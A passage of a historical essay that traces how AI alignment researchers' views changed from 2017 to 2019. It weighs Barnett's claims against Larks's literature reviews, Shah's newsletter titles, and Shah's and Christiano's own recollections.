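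The records support part of his argument, since they show that people took the difficulty of specifying values seriously. In a 2017 review, Larks welcomed about 95 papers on the problems that Amodei and colleagues had set out the year before, including how to avoid side effects like the broken vase. Larks also agreed that human values might be so complex that designers would very likely get some of them wrong, with catastrophic results in a highly capable system.

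But the same review contains the distinction that Barnett suspected people of inventing later. Larks did not want to give much credit to work that improved "local" safety without addressing the big problems, because it probably brought unsafe human-level AI closer. Larks thought there were many such papers but declined to name them. Another commenter reminded Barnett of a remark by Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, that seemed to make a similar point about research on robots and vases. Barnett instead read the remark as a demand for solutions that would also work for far more intelligent systems.

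The newsletter's titles offer a rough check on how typical the 2019 post was. Issues 54 to 78 cover spring 2019 to the end of the year.

| Subject of the title | Issues |
|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences, or limiting a system's impact | 3 |
| Other problems with objectives: Stuart Russell's case against fixed goals, and systems that tamper with their rewards | 2 |
| Trained systems that develop goals of their own | 2 |
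| Everything else, including policy, robustness and general AI research | 18 |

Specifying what people want was a regular subject, but it did not dominate. The count of issue titles is crude, since each title covers only one or two of an issue's items and some could fit under more than one heading. The yearly reviews do not rank problems by difficulty either. *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (Larks, 2019), which Shah featured in issue 78, was meant to help donors compare organisations, as in earlier years.

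Shah's reply to Barnett supports Barnett's claim about LessWrong but weakens the choice of Shah's post as an example. Shah recalled that when he joined the field in late 2017, he did think of the problem as designing the right goal for an AI system to pursue, which he now considered clearly wrong. By late 2018 he was publishing a series of posts against that view, mainly because he thought LessWrong was far too attached to it.

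Shah also explained why a researcher's papers can lag behind their beliefs. He had continued some projects based on his earlier view, partly because he likes to finish what he starts and partly because he needed a doctoral thesis. He warned against relying too heavily on papers and posts written for machine learning researchers, since authors could not always give their real reasons. He had heard of a reviewer who found a paper technically sound but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by AGI safety, which the reviewer did not believe in.

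A historian who follows this advice must still be careful, because an author can use it to explain away almost anything. It is most convincing when another dated source supports it, as the late 2018 posts do here. Barnett's reading of what the field believed is too simple. The written evidence from 2017 to 2019 shows some people working hard on specifying values while others doubted, sometimes in the same document, that this work would help with the most dangerous systems.

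### Causes that only participants could supply

Replies like Shah's are short histories written by people who took part. They include causes that are missing from the running records, and in a few cases the replies and the records can be compared.

Shah recalled that OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a complicated computer game, had astonished him in June 2018, both because it worked and because the method was so simple. It took him at least several months to make sense of it. He dated his present views to early or mid-2019, and still broadly agreed with what he had said in a conversation that August. These dates fit what he said in 2021 about which of his old newsletter opinions he still held, which is reassuring, though both accounts rely on his memory. The newsletter shows that his judgements changed, and his later recollection of OpenAI Five gives one reason why.

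In his reply to Barnett, Christiano wrote that by 2017 he had expected training on human feedback to work well with language models. He said this had influenced his choice of research and his discussions inside OpenAI, but had not come across clearly in his public writing. If he is right, at least one of the 2017 paper's authors foresaw part of what later made it famous, and no compiler using public sources could have known.

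Christiano acknowledged that his reading of his own past was probably very biased, and invited others to find posts that contradicted it. He also checked his memory against forecasts he had shared in autumn 2018, which gave a 7.5% chance that systems trained on short tasks, with human feedback or something similar, would transform society by 2028. He gave another 7.5% chance that such training would produce capable enough models by then but engineering problems would delay their effects. He mainly expected AI to learn by trial and error over long tasks, as systems for playing games did. So he expected the method to work with language models, but thought it fairly unlikely to be enough to transform the world within ten years.

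Christiano also gave a reason for the decline of iterated amplification, a way of supervising AI by breaking large tasks into smaller ones. It had its own heading in the earlier records but not in the shallow reviews, and the headings alone do not show whether the idea had failed, changed its name or gone out of fashion. Christiano wrote that he had overestimated the importance of dividing up tasks. Models could do more than he had expected by writing out their reasoning in a single sequence, so elaborate schemes seemed less necessary, and they also looked harder to carry out.

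These accounts also have omissions. Neither Shah nor Christiano mentioned MIRI's secret research programme or Conjecture's Cognitive Software, both of which became inactive. The omissions are understandable, because Barnett had asked what people used to believe and each man was answering for himself. But a history built mainly from such recollections would favour ideas whose supporters stayed in the field and were still arguing about them. The shallow reviews' lists of inactive agendas are a better source for the other ideas, though they seldom explain why a project stopped.

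Participants' judgments can also go out of date. Around 2023, Christiano said he had been wrong to expect so much from training by trial and error over long tasks. About a year later, another commenter asked whether he had been as wrong as he thought, since companies were now using this kind of training to build models that reason at length before answering.
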